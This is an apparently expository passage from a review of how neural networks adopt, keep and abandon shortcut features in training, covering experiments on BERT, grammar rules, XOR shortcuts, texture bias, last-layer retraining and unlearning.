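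This suggests that a run's position early in fine-tuning helps predict its final heuristic. To make such a prediction, researchers would fine-tune many copies for a while, compute the gaps between them and see where each copy lies. A copy near the centre of a group will probably stay there, but one near the boundary could end up in either group. The method requires no conflict test, so researchers might be able to detect that runs are diverging before they know which heuristics are involved. For MNLI, gaps computed on the training examples alone were also closely related to the HANS scores.

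Early prediction remains a proposal, though, because Juneja and colleagues did not report how often such forecasts would be correct. It also takes a lot of compute, since comparing 100 networks with one another took 114 hours of GPU time. Designers who already know which heuristic worries them can test each copy for it directly, which takes much less compute.

The evidence for entrenchment also comes from QQP, the task where the groups are least clearly tied to a known heuristic. On a QQP conflict test made by reordering words, the groups' average F1 scores (a measure that combines missed and false matches) were 0.436 and 0.424. The gap between their ordinary F1 scores, 0.879 and 0.872, was larger relative to the variation within each group. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that word order may not be the real difference between the QQP groups. The runs became entrenched in a basin, and the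 link between basin and a particular rule is weaker for QQP than for MNLI.

The learning rate may also have contributed. The standard BERT recipe lowers it steadily towards zero after a short warm-up, and these runs lasted only three epochs. Drift near the boundary is more informative because it happened despite the falling rate.

Two variations suggest that the starting point of fine-tuning affects whether separate groups form. When Juneja and colleagues trained the new output layer alone before training the rest of the network, the groups nearly disappeared. Training that layer alone has a single minimum, so all the runs began the main stage from about the same place. The groups were also absent in RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but longer pretraining, and which did considerably better on the HANS pairs. In a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of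 48 networks fell outside the main group. Distinct groups with different heuristics therefore appear with some combinations of model, task and training recipe, but not all.

### Runs that keep changing rules

Juneja and colleagues had only three snapshots of each run. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024, revised 2025), Tian Qin, Naomi Saphra and David Alvarez-Melis trained small transformers from scratch for 300,000 steps with 50 seeds and saved each network every 2,000 steps.

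The main task is turning statements into questions. To turn "The dog will chase the cats that can swim" into a question, a network has to move "will" to the front. It can do this with a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, or a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause and so requires a hierarchical analysis of the sentence. Both rules give the same result for every question in the training data, but different results for "The dog that can swim will bark". The linear rule produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?" and the hierarchical rule produces "Will the dog that can swim bark?"

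On a conflict test made of such sentences, a network that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%. To measure how much a run's score $A_t$ moves between saved networks, Qin and colleagues used its total variation:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\bigl|A_t-A_{t-1}\bigr|$$

Here $T$ is the set of checkpoints, the points in training at which the network was saved. The total variation is 0 for a run whose score never changes, about 0.7 percentage points for one that rises steadily from 0% to 100% over 150 checkpoints, and 20 points for one that swings by 20 points at every checkpoint.

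Total variation does not show when the changes happened. A run that swings by 60 points at each of its first 25 checkpoints and then stays still has a total variation of 10 points, the same as a run that swings by 10 points at all 150. The full training curves are therefore better evidence on timing.

On the original training data, every run had reached 0% on the conflict test by the time the training loss levelled off, so all the networks were following the linear rule. The conflict scores then began to rise, although accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. In many runs the scores swung widely as they rose, and in some they were still swinging at the end of training, even though the learning rate fell throughout.

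Testing these networks when the loss levelled off would have shown complete agreement between seeds and a perfectly consistent rule, but both results would have been misleading about the final outcome.

### What the oscillating runs show about deadlines

The oscillating runs change rules on unchanged data after any early point one might choose, so there is no early deadline by which every run has settled on a rule. Their last checkpoint is also a poor guide to a final choice, because some of them would have scored very differently if training had ended a few thousand steps earlier.

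The choice of rule may still become fixed early in particular runs or on particular data. Qin and colleagues trained networks on five mixtures of data, each with 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements that the network only had to repeat. Some of the statements had a clause in the middle, as in "The dog that can swim will bark", which favours the hierarchical rule. The others had extra clauses at the end, which favours the linear rule. In every mixture, the runs with stable scores ended at either 0% or 100%. The less stable a run was, the less consistently it applied one rule.

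Mixing the two kinds of statement produced more unstable runs than using mostly one kind. When 10% of the statements favoured the linear rule, some stable runs still consistently followed one rule and some the other, depending on the seed. So the data affected both which rule a run was likely to adopt and whether it became stable. A second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, showed a similar relation between stability and consistent use of a rule.

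A stable run may not have adopted a general rule. When all the repeated statements used fewer than five sentence structures, the networks became stable by memorising how to treat those structures. They applied the hierarchical rule to familiar structures but scored about 25%, roughly chance, on very different ones. Training was unstable with 5 to 20 structures, and with 50 or more the networks reliably adopted the hierarchical rule. A flat score therefore indicates a general rule only if it is near 0% or 100%.

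Surprisingly, the swings could continue even as the learning rate fell. A plausible explanation is that these networks contain both rules at nearly equal strength, so a small change in the weights is enough to switch which one determines the answer. The linear model behaves the same way when its two products are almost equal. But the small-step equations do not produce repeated reversals, so something else must keep shifting the balance, perhaps the differences between batches.

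This task also has an unusual source of continuing error, because the networks are trained to predict every word of each sentence, including random nouns and verbs that no rule could predict. The loss therefore cannot fall to zero, and the weights keep receiving gradients long after the networks have mastered the questions. A classifier that fits every label would have much smaller gradients left to change its rule.

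The swings show only that the run had not settled on a rule as training continued on the same data. They do not show that random noise decides the outcome, because copies of an oscillating run might all swing the same way even if trained on different batches.

### A harder but better feature overtakes

In the grammar task, both rules fit the training questions perfectly, so the questions don't favour switching from one to the other. Overtaking is simpler when the feature that a network learns first also leads to more mistakes. Hermann and Lampinen recorded such a case with their strings of 32 binary digits, which have an easy feature in one half and a hard one in the other.

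The network had five layers and trained on 256 strings. The easy feature matched the label 65% of the time and the hard one 90%. Each update used all 256 strings, so there was no noise from random batches. Reliance on each feature was tested by making the other one uninformative, and the results were averaged over five runs.

Before training, a simple classifier called a decoder could correctly read the easy feature's value from the network's internal activity about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It could not read the hard feature at all. The network learned the easy feature first, and its use of that feature rose sharply early in training. As it learned the hard feature, it used the easy one less, and the hard feature became dominant.

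The change was incomplete, as the network still made some use of the easy feature at the end and used the hard feature less than 80% of the time. The best possible classifier would follow the hard feature on every string, because the hard feature is right in 83% of the cases where the two features disagree. They disagree on 38% of strings ($0.9\times0.35+0.1\times0.65=0.38$).

Whether the hard feature overtook the easy one also depended on how often the easy feature matched the label. When it matched 80% of the time, the trained network still preferred it, although the hard feature would have been right in 69% of the cases where the two disagreed. This fits the account of residuals. A network that follows the easy feature gets about 90 of the 256 training strings wrong when the feature matches the label 65% of the time, but only about 51 when it matches 80% of the time. If the network can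 memorise most of those 51, little error remains from which to learn the hard feature. Hermann and Lampinen did not test this explanation, and the hard feature might also have been slowly overtaking the easy one when training ended.

### How far the losing feature disappears

Hermann and Lampinen measured how much of a neglected feature remains in a network by training decoders on the activity of its last hidden layer while keeping the network fixed.

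Decoders could read the easy feature fairly well even when it had no relation to the label, but they could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. A more flexible decoder with its own hidden layer, trained on 2,048 strings, did little better, so the hard feature had not merely become difficult for a simple decoder to read.

However, decoders could still recover a single input digit with about 80% accuracy, even from the half of the string that had no relation to the label. The network had kept much of the information about individual digits but did not compute the combination of digits that makes up the hard feature. Reversing a choice is therefore likely to take more effort when the easy feature was chosen, because the network would have to learn that combination before it could use the hard feature. If the hard feature was chosen instead, the easy one would be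 available almost at once.

Image networks showed a similar loss. Hermann and Lampinen trained two networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on pictures with controlled shapes, textures and colours. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour remained almost perfectly readable in AlexNet, but shape became less readable than in the untrained network in two of the three layers they examined. Texture also became less readable than in the untrained network in one layer when texture and shape both predicted the label. Training can thus weaken a network's representation of a feature even when that feature perfectly predicts the label.

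Partial correlation with the target feature did surprisingly little to keep another feature readable. In one series of experiments, the target feature always gave the right label, and a second feature matched it to varying degrees. Training made the second feature less readable by about the same amount at most levels of correlation. It became slightly more readable than before training only when it matched the target 90% of the time.

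These decoding results show whether the information is present, but not how quickly gradient descent would use it. Measuring that speed requires further training on data that make the losing feature useful.

### How long can a shortcut keep the lead?

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a more exact, theoretical account of a race much like the one in the binary strings. Each input has $d$ values, which are either +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, a rule called XOR (exclusive or). The third value is a shortcut that agrees with the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples.

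As with the hard feature in the binary strings, neither of the first two values predicts the label by itself. The shortcut does, so it gets a strong gradient from the beginning. In the early phase of the analysis, both features grow at a rate proportional to their current size, but the shortcut also receives a push that is larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$, or about 100 with 10,000 input values.

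Their theorem concerns a two-layer ReLU network trained on the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy) for about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, with new examples at every step. Margalit Glasgow proved in 2024 that such a network can learn XOR in that many steps when there is no shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that when there is a shortcut, the network's accuracy instead approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on examples where it is wrong.

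The proof requires large batches, small starting weights and a nearly perfect shortcut. Exceptions to the shortcut must become rarer as the inputs get longer, with $\lambda$ shrinking faster than $1/\log(d)$. The theorem shows that the shortcut wins by a certain training step, but not whether XOR would overtake it later.

The growth of the shortcut shows why later overtaking is possible. Once the shortcut dominates, its weight $w$ changes at each step by about

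$$\Delta w\approx \eta\,w\,\bigl(1-\lambda-\psi\bigr)$$

where $\psi$ is the confidence that the shortcut gives the network in its answers, between 0 and 1. The shortcut gains strength as long as this confidence is below its true reliability, $1-\lambda$, and loses strength if it goes higher. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, for example, confidence settles near 90%. The network then still has a residual on every example, from which it can learn XOR.

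For a simplified network with one hidden unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculated how long this takes. Suppose the shortcut has reached its balance point and the XOR signal is still tiny, with strength $s_0$. The signal grows at the rate $R$ and overtakes after a time $\tau$ (steps multiplied by the learning rate):

$$R=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,g,\qquad \tau=\frac{\ln\bigl(\sqrt{g}/s_0\bigr)}{R},\qquad g=\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

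With $s_0=0.001$, the formulas give:

| Examples the shortcut gets right | Growth rate of the XOR signal | Time until XOR overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.40 | about 18 |
| 99% | 0.09 | about 84 |
| 99.9% | 0.014 | about 570 |

Making exceptions ten times rarer makes the wait four to seven times as long, so a nearly perfect shortcut can look permanent in a run of ordinary length even if the better rule would eventually replace it. This is consistent with the theorem, whose condition on $\lambda$ makes the wait longer than the training time the theorem covers. The formulas ignore the effect of the growing signal on the shortcut until just before the crossing, and no one has proved the result for a full network.

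Simulations with 100 input values and ten hidden units followed the same course. When $\lambda$ was large enough, the shortcut's weights rose and then fell, and several units began to respond to XOR around step 500. Wider networks trained with the weakest shortcuts eventually classified even the exceptions correctly.

Some units in these networks came to respond to XOR while others kept responding to the shortcut, with little overlap between the two groups. Qiu, Kuang and Goel had found the same division in *Complexity Matters* (2024), which used artificial tasks with adjustable difficulty. Some of their features were parities, which depend on a whole group of values at once and become exponentially harder to learn as the group grows. Others were staircase functions, in which learning a simple part helps the network learn the next one. An easier shortcut delayed the intended feature more,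 and the network usually kept the shortcut after learning the intended feature.

A conflict test would correctly show that such a network's outputs now follow a different feature. But both features are still available inside the network, so retraining only the last layer can sometimes change which one it follows.

### When more data changes the preferred feature

These cases all compare earlier and later stages of training, but a preference can also change because the network has more examples to learn from. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains such changes through the minimum description length principle, under which the best model of a dataset is the one that allows the shortest complete description of it.

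Imagine sending someone the labels of $N$ pictures that they already have. The sender first describes a rule for predicting the labels, at a cost of $L$ bits, and then supplies the information that the rule leaves out, at an average cost of $\ell$ bits per picture. The total is

$$C(N)=L+N\ell$$

A simple shortcut has a small $L$ but a large $\ell$, and a complex, accurate rule has the opposite. The complex rule gives the shorter description once the dataset is larger than

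$$N^*=\frac{L_{\text{complex}}-L_{\text{simple}}}{\ell_{\text{simple}}-\ell_{\text{complex}}}$$

Suppose that colour predicts a label 75% of the time, that the shape of a digit predicts it perfectly, and that the shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe. Correcting the colour rule's errors takes about 0.81 bits per picture, so shape becomes the better choice above about 1,230 pictures. If colour were right 90% of the time, corrections would take about 0.47 bits per picture, and shape would become the better choice only above about 2,130. The 1,000 bits is an invented figure, but the direction of the effect matches the experiments.

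Nobody can calculate the shortest description of a trained network exactly. Marty and colleagues estimated it from how much data a network needs to learn the feature. They trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only that feature was informative, and added up the extra loss on new examples:

$$L\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\ell_i-\ell_N\bigr)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on the next example after the network has learned from only the examples before it. A feature counts as simple if this loss falls quickly. The account therefore uses separate measurements of each feature's difficulty to predict which one a network will use when both are available, but it does not explain why one feature is easier to learn than another.

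They tested the predictions on handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit is at least 5. In one set of experiments, colour was easier to use than the digit's shape but less reliable. Networks trained on small datasets relied mainly on colour, and those trained on larger ones relied mainly on shape. In another set, 15% of the labels did not match the digit, and the meaning of the colour depended on a pattern in the last column of pixels. A network could use the colour and the pattern together to predict every label, but it first had to memorise 100 patterns. With enough data, networks switched from the digit's shape to this more complicated cue.

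In the second case, the better predictor was the one designers would want a network to ignore. More data made the network less robust, because the pattern and the colour would stop being predictive in new conditions.

Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This strongly supports the account in a small network with two hidden layers and features designed to be separate. The networks changed their preference gradually and could use part of each feature near the crossing point, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. The account also does not yet cover the many partly predictive, interacting features in ordinary data.

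### Longer training and larger datasets

Marty and colleagues trained new networks from random weights for each dataset size, so their result does not show that a network first trained on 500 pictures would switch if it were later trained on 50,000. Such a network would start the later training with weights already adapted to the shortcut, and Ash and Adams found in their warm-starting experiments that early training can have lasting effects even when the new data come from the same source.

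| Experiment or theory | What increases | What happens to the choice |
|---|---|---|
| BERT on question pairs | Training time, with fixed data | Networks near the boundary drift, central ones become entrenched |
| Linear and hierarchical grammar | Training time, with fixed data | Some runs settle on a rule, others oscillate |
| Binary strings | Training time, with 256 fixed strings | The harder feature overtakes an easy one that is right 65% of the time |
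| XOR with a shortcut | Training time and the number of examples together | A near-perfect shortcut leads throughout the period the proof covers, a weaker one can lose its lead |
| Digits with colour | Dataset size, with a new network each time | The more complex and more predictive feature takes over |

The XOR analysis belongs to both categories because each step uses new examples, so doubling the steps also doubles the data. The network therefore has no opportunity to memorise particular exceptions to the shortcut.

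A network that relies on colour can memorise the few miscoloured digits in a small training set. Almost no error then remains, so further training has little effect. A much larger set may contain too many exceptions to memorise easily, so they keep producing errors that push the network towards shape. The size of a fixed dataset may therefore determine whether the network can switch to a better feature at all, while training time may determine whether it has switched yet.

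The digit experiments cannot fully separate these two effects. Marty and colleagues stopped each run after three epochs without a clear improvement. A network can stay on a plateau for a long time while a better feature is still too weak to affect its output, so some networks trained on smaller datasets might have switched to shape if training had continued.

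## Experiments that change which feature predicts the answer midway

In the runs described so far, each feature predicted the label as well at the end of training as at the start. To test whether a network's choice of feature survives a change in the data, an experimenter has to train the network until it follows one feature, then switch to data in which another feature predicts the label better.

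If the network follows the new feature after retraining, its behaviour has reversed, but it may still carry internal traces of the earlier phase that a network trained only on the new data would not have. Finding such traces requires looking inside the network or training it further.

### When texture becomes a perfect predictor

Park and colleagues changed the training data partway through to favour a shortcut. They laid one of ten artificial textures, one per class, over each CIFAR-10 photograph. In the early phase, the texture matched the photograph's class with probability $p$, so with ten classes it was useless at $p=0.10$. They then trained for up to 48 more epochs on pictures whose texture always matched the class. The table gives shares of answers on conflict pictures, averaged over a small convolutional network and ResNet-18 with three seeds each.

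| Match probability early on | Before the switch: object / texture | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.305 / 0.068 | 0.047 / 0.827 | 0.000 / 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 0.243 / 0.290 | 0.017 / 0.941 | 0.000 / 1.000 |
| 0.50 | 0.154 / 0.558 | 0.006 / 0.981 | 0.000 / 1.000 |
| 0.75 | 0.088 / 0.747 | 0.002 / 0.994 | 0.000 / 1.000 |

Before the switch, early training clearly affected which feature the networks used. One epoch after the switch, most of that effect had gone, and after 48 epochs none remained. The networks abandoned the object even though it still indicated the class in every picture and they could have kept using it to fit the new data.

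This was a fairly weak test of whether an early choice lasts, though. Even the networks trained with useless textures named the object on only 31% of conflict pictures, so they were still making many errors at the switch. Using texture could remove those errors almost at once. A network that already recognised nearly every object would have had much less to gain from texture.

The digit task in the same paper is closer to that case. Park and colleagues drew handwritten digits in textured strokes, varied how often the texture matched the digit, and then trained for one epoch on data that favoured texture. The networks' early training still affected their answers. A small convolutional network that began with $p=0.25$ named the digit on 63% of conflict pictures and the texture on 14%, while one that began with $p=0.75$ named the digit on 13% and the texture on 78%. A small attention-based network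 named the digit more often, on 95% of conflict pictures after starting at $p=0.25$ and 48% after starting at $p=1$.

Digits are easier to learn than photographed objects, so the digit networks probably had less error left for texture to reduce. One epoch of digits also probably involves far fewer updates than one epoch of CIFAR-10, because the digit collection holds about 1,800 images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The digit results stop after that one epoch, so the early advantage might only have delayed the switch to texture. The paper gives no learning rate for either task, which makes the speeds hard to compare with those in other work.

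Park and colleagues also fitted classifiers to frozen, already trained networks. Those classifiers have no early phase of their own, so these results don't show when a network's choice of feature becomes fixed.

### Breaking a shortcut's link to the label

The best experiment in the opposite direction is in *Stable but Wrong*, by Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026). They trained ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures for 30 epochs, then added a faint 4×4-pixel square to the lower right corner of every automobile picture in the training set and continued training. The labels stayed correct, so the square was an extra way to recognise automobiles.

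The networks came to rely on the marker slowly. Before it appeared, they recognised about 90% of automobiles in the test set. After ten epochs with the marker, accuracy on unmarked automobiles had fallen by about 12 percentage points, and after twenty epochs by about 28. The standard deviation across seeds was 19 points at twenty epochs.

To measure how much the networks relied on the marker, Zhang and colleagues added it to 9,000 test pictures of other things. The networks changed their answers on 33.5% of these pictures after training with the marker, compared with 1.2% before it appeared in training.

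They then continued training with a small number of new examples. About half were marked pictures of other things with their true labels, such as a frog with the marker and the label "frog". The rest were unmarked automobiles. Control networks received the same pictures without any markers. Each round lasted five short epochs, and each epoch also replayed 5,000 other pictures. The rounds used the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.0003, down from 0.001 in the original training.

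| New examples | Share of answers the marker changes, after counterexamples | Same, after control pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.198 | 0.247 |
| 50 | 0.101 | 0.248 |
| 200 | 0.058 | 0.257 |

With 50 new examples, only about 25 of which contradicted the shortcut, the networks lost 72% of their acquired reliance on it. Accuracy on unmarked automobiles rose from 48% to 81%. At a batch size of 128, the repair took roughly 200 updates, compared with almost 4,000 for the ten epochs in which they learned the marker.

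The residual probably accounts for much of this difference. When the marker appeared, the networks already classified most automobiles correctly, so learning the marker could remove little error. A marked frog that the network classifies as an automobile produces a large error, and training on each such picture directly weakens the network's reliance on the marker. The networks had also spent 30 epochs learning what automobiles look like before the shortcut was introduced, and they retained much of that knowledge. A network trained with the shortcut from the first epoch might recover more slowly.

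Recovery was incomplete even with 200 new examples, as the marker still changed answers about five times as often as in the clean networks. Five epochs may have been too few for a full recovery, but Zhang and colleagues did not follow these networks for longer.

### Data that leave the shortcut out

A designer who finds a shortcut may retrain the network on pictures that don't contain it. This is a much weaker change than retraining on pictures where the shortcut predicts the wrong answer, because the network can learn to classify pictures without the shortcut correctly and still follow the shortcut whenever it appears.

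Lubana and colleagues showed how weak it can be with their networks that predicted the class from the position of a small box. The earlier retraining at different learning rates lasted 100 epochs. In a further experiment, they used only 2,500 pictures without the box. The results below are for ResNet-18 networks whose original training pictures contained the box 60% of the time.

| Retraining on pictures without the box | Accuracy without the box | Accuracy with the box in a random position | Answers that follow the box when the object is replaced |
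|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, small learning rate | 75.8% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Whole network, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Last layer only | 71.6% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

All four methods perform similarly on pictures without the box, but the ordinary methods fail badly when the box is in a random position, because the networks still rely on it.

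Connectivity-based fine-tuning, the researchers' own method, adds two terms to the loss. The first pushes the weights to a point separated from the old weights by a loss barrier. The second makes the network's average internal activity for each class the same with and without the box. The second term requires pictures that contain the box, so the method uses information that the others lacked.

Surprisingly, networks that had relied on the box more completely were easier to change. At the medium learning rate, networks that had seen the box in 60% of their original pictures reached 23.6% accuracy with a randomly placed box, while those that had seen it in 90% reached 49.6%. When the box had appeared in every picture and always indicated the correct answer, fine-tuning in the 100-epoch experiment changed the networks' behaviour even at a small learning rate.

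Lubana and colleagues explain the extreme case by saying that such a network has learned nothing about objects, so it has to change to classify pictures without a box. A network that saw some pictures without the box has already learned to recognise objects in them. It therefore makes few errors on the new pictures, and training on them does little to reduce its reliance on the box. A network's choice of feature can thus persist because it already knows the alternative and uses it only when the shortcut is absent.

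### Retraining only the last layer

If a network already represents the neglected feature, it may be enough to change how the network uses it. The last layer of a classifier usually takes a weighted sum of the activity below it:

$$f(x) = W^\top \phi(x)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the output of the layers before the last, and $W$ is the last layer's weights. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, kept $\phi$ fixed, discarded $W$ and trained a new one on a small balanced dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. With $\phi$ fixed, this is logistic regression, so the loss has a single minimum and the last layer's earlier reliance on the shortcut does not affect the new weights.

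The main test used Waterbirds, a set of artificial pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The background matched the bird in 95% of the training pictures. Ordinary training gave 74.9% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, and training a new last layer raised this to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the network had stopped relying on the background, which usually matched the bird. On a task of classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, where gender was the shortcut, accuracy on the worst group rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

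These networks started from ImageNet weights, so they had probably learned many features of birds and people before being trained on data with the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half was harder to classify and showed one of two other digits, a coat or dress, or a car or truck.

When the halves always agreed in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group of conflict pictures. With a new last layer, they could still classify the harder bottom half well if it showed digits or clothes, but not if it showed cars and trucks. When the halves disagreed in just 1% of the training pictures, networks with a new last layer did nearly as well on all three tasks as a network trained on the bottom half alone.

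This helps explain why other researchers found that training suppresses neglected features. Suppression was strongest when the shortcut predicted the answer perfectly and the neglected feature was much harder to learn. In that case, the earlier layers don't represent the neglected feature, so they have to learn it before a new last layer can use it.

Texture on ImageNet falls in between. An ordinary ResNet-50 gave the shape answer on 21.4% of conflict images. Retraining only its last layer on pictures with their original textures removed raised this to 34.0%, while a network trained from scratch on such pictures reached 81.4%. Retraining the last layer therefore closed only about a fifth of the gap between the two networks. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.0% to 65.1%.

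Later tests have been less favourable. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data. They found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group, but the retrained networks remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

In Lubana and colleagues' box experiment, training a new last layer reduced the network's reliance on the box but left much of it. The new pictures contained no boxes, so there were no examples in which the box and the object indicated different answers, and nothing in the data favored giving the box a low weight. The result is therefore not really a failure of the original method.

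### Where in the network a shortcut is learned

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) tested whether the shortcut is in the last layer, as the success of last-layer retraining might suggest. It divided networks into six blocks and trained some blocks on pictures with a shortcut and others on pictures without it. The blocks were trained in parallel so that each could adapt to its neighbours. The study covered four network designs and three image tasks, mostly starting from ImageNet weights.

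In one task, a handwritten digit blended strongly into the corner of each CIFAR-10 picture almost always matched the class. A ResNet-18 trained entirely on such pictures had an error of 25.3% on pictures where the digit was random, compared with 4.3% for a network trained entirely on pictures with random digits.

The researchers then trained only the last layer on the clean pictures and measured how much of this extra error disappeared. In ResNet-18, this removed 76% of it, which implies an error of about 9%. Across the four designs and three tasks, it removed between 67% and 88% when the shortcut was nearly perfect. The earlier layers had therefore kept most of what the network needed to recognise the objects.

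In the opposite arrangement, the earlier blocks learned from clean pictures and only the last layer learned from pictures with the shortcut. The network hardly picked up the shortcut in the corner-digit and bird tasks, but in the hair-colour task this arrangement produced up to 17.5% of the extra error. A last layer comes to depend on a shortcut mainly when the earlier layers have learned to make the shortcut prominent.

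No single block caused the whole effect, and the blocks that mattered most for encoding the shortcut varied with the task. These were the early and middle blocks for the corner digit and a later block for gender in the hair-colour task.

These experiments do not reverse a choice of feature, because the blocks were trained on different data from the start. But they suggest that after last-layer retraining, the earlier layers probably still extract the shortcut, even though the new last layer can give it a low weight. The shortcut would then remain available if the data change again.

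### Is a shortcut slower to leave than to adopt?

The table compares the experiments. The last row in its upper half covers a network from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. The network was trained on a mixture of ordinary and retextured pictures, then on ordinary ones alone. Kirichenko and colleagues measured which features it relied on.

| Experiment | Change in the data | Length of retraining | Result |
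|---|---|---|---|
| **Towards the easier feature** | | | |
| Park and colleagues, photographs | Texture goes from useless to perfect | 1 epoch | Texture answers rise from 7% to 83% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Automobiles gain a marker | 20 epochs | Accuracy on unmarked automobiles falls by 28 points |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, ImageNet | Retextured pictures removed | Not given | Shape answers 20.5%, against 34.7% in a network trained on the mixture |
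| **Away from the easier feature** | | | |
| Zhang and colleagues | 50 new examples, half of them contradicting the marker | 5 short epochs | Reliance falls by 72% |
| Lubana and colleagues | Box removed | 100 epochs | Reliance persists at small and medium learning rates, unless the box had been a perfect cue |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, birds | Backgrounds balanced | Last layer only | Accuracy on the worst group rises from 75% to 93% |

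These studies show no consistent difference in speed between the two directions. None of them made the same change forwards and backwards in one network at one learning rate, so the speeds are not strictly comparable. Zhang and colleagues came closest and found that the return was faster than the adoption, but their counterexamples were chosen to counter the marker. An experimenter could use Park and colleagues' design for a proper comparison by training one set of networks with $p$ going from 0.10 to 1 and another from 1 to 0.10, then counting the updates that each needs.

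Even that comparison would mix any delay caused by the old choice with the time any network needs to learn the new feature, which is usually harder than the shortcut. To separate the two, the experimenter also needs a fresh network trained only on the new data. In the linear model, the old choice adds a long delay only when the old feature still predicts the answer nearly as well as the new one.

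Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, come close to measuring such a delay. Their networks, with 32 hidden units, classified eight objects described by three two-valued features. One feature gave the right class for six of the objects and the wrong class for the other two. Before this task, some networks had learned a rule based on a single feature, and others had learned an XOR rule over two features.

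By the end of the main task, networks with the single-feature background classified 70.8% of the exceptions correctly, compared with 73.8% for those with the XOR background. Learning a simple rule first seems to have slightly reduced accuracy on the exceptions. However, the comparison did not include networks trained only on the main task, so part of the gap may come from a benefit of learning XOR first.

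Rubruck and colleagues also held back the exceptions at first, then increased their share to half of the examples. Accuracy on exceptions initially dropped to about 22%, as the networks applied the simple rule to everything, but it ended up 7 points higher than in networks that had seen the same total number of exceptions in a constant mixture. About 4 points of the advantage remained after all the networks trained on an identical final block. Learning the simple rule strongly at first therefore did no lasting harm when later data contradicted it often enough.

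There is one theoretical case in which leaving a shortcut takes about as long as starting again. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, study unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of certain training examples without retraining from scratch. Their small model has an easy shortcut that is always right and a harder XOR feature. In a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the examples, the XOR feature has strength $\varepsilon$ and points to the right label. In the remaining fraction $\varepsilon$, it has strength $1-\varepsilon$ and points to the wrong one. Its average correlation with the label is then

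$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon \;-\; \varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon) = 0$$

A network trained on all the examples follows the shortcut and never learns XOR. If the experimenter deletes the misleading examples, however small a fraction they are, a new network trained on the rest learns to rely almost entirely on XOR.

Dolgova and colleagues then start from the network that follows the shortcut and use gradient ascent to raise the loss on the deleted examples. They prove that if the starting weights are small enough or the shortcut is strong enough, reaching the fresh network's balance of features takes nearly as long as training the fresh network did. Another common method, which trains on the deleted examples with random labels, never reaches that balance, even when combined with further training on the remaining examples.

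This theorem does not cover ordinary training on contradicting data, which gives the network more direct information about what to learn. It also sets a demanding target, because the fresh network keeps moving towards XOR throughout training. Still, in this model the shortcut does not help the network learn the missing feature, which it has to build almost from nothing.

### Traces that remain after behaviour converges

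A network whose outputs have changed may still differ internally from one that never followed the old feature. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, looked for such differences in small convolutional networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. Two networks started from the same weights. One trained on the digits 0 to 4 for ten epochs and then on 5 to 9 for ten more, while the other trained on them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order. The learning rate was 0.05 throughout.

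Mutlu counted a pair as matched if both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Within 10,000 updates, 16 of the 20 pairs met this standard. The matched networks still gave different answers on about 3% of pictures.

To compare the networks internally, Mutlu used centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ be a table of one network's activity in a given layer, with a row for each picture and a column for each unit, after subtracting each unit's average. Let $Y$ be the same table for the other network. Then

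$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The measure compares which pictures the two networks treat as similar. It equals 1 if these patterns of similarity are the same apart from their overall scale, and 0 if they are unrelated. Putting the units in a different order does not affect it, which avoids a problem that complicates comparisons between weights.

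Mutlu's history score is 1 minus the average CKA of two layers, so identical representations score 0. The matched pairs averaged 0.139. In a separate run of five pairs, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates on the common data and 0.190 after 50,000 (about 128 passes through the data). With only five pairs, the rise may be due to chance, but the difference in representations did not fade.

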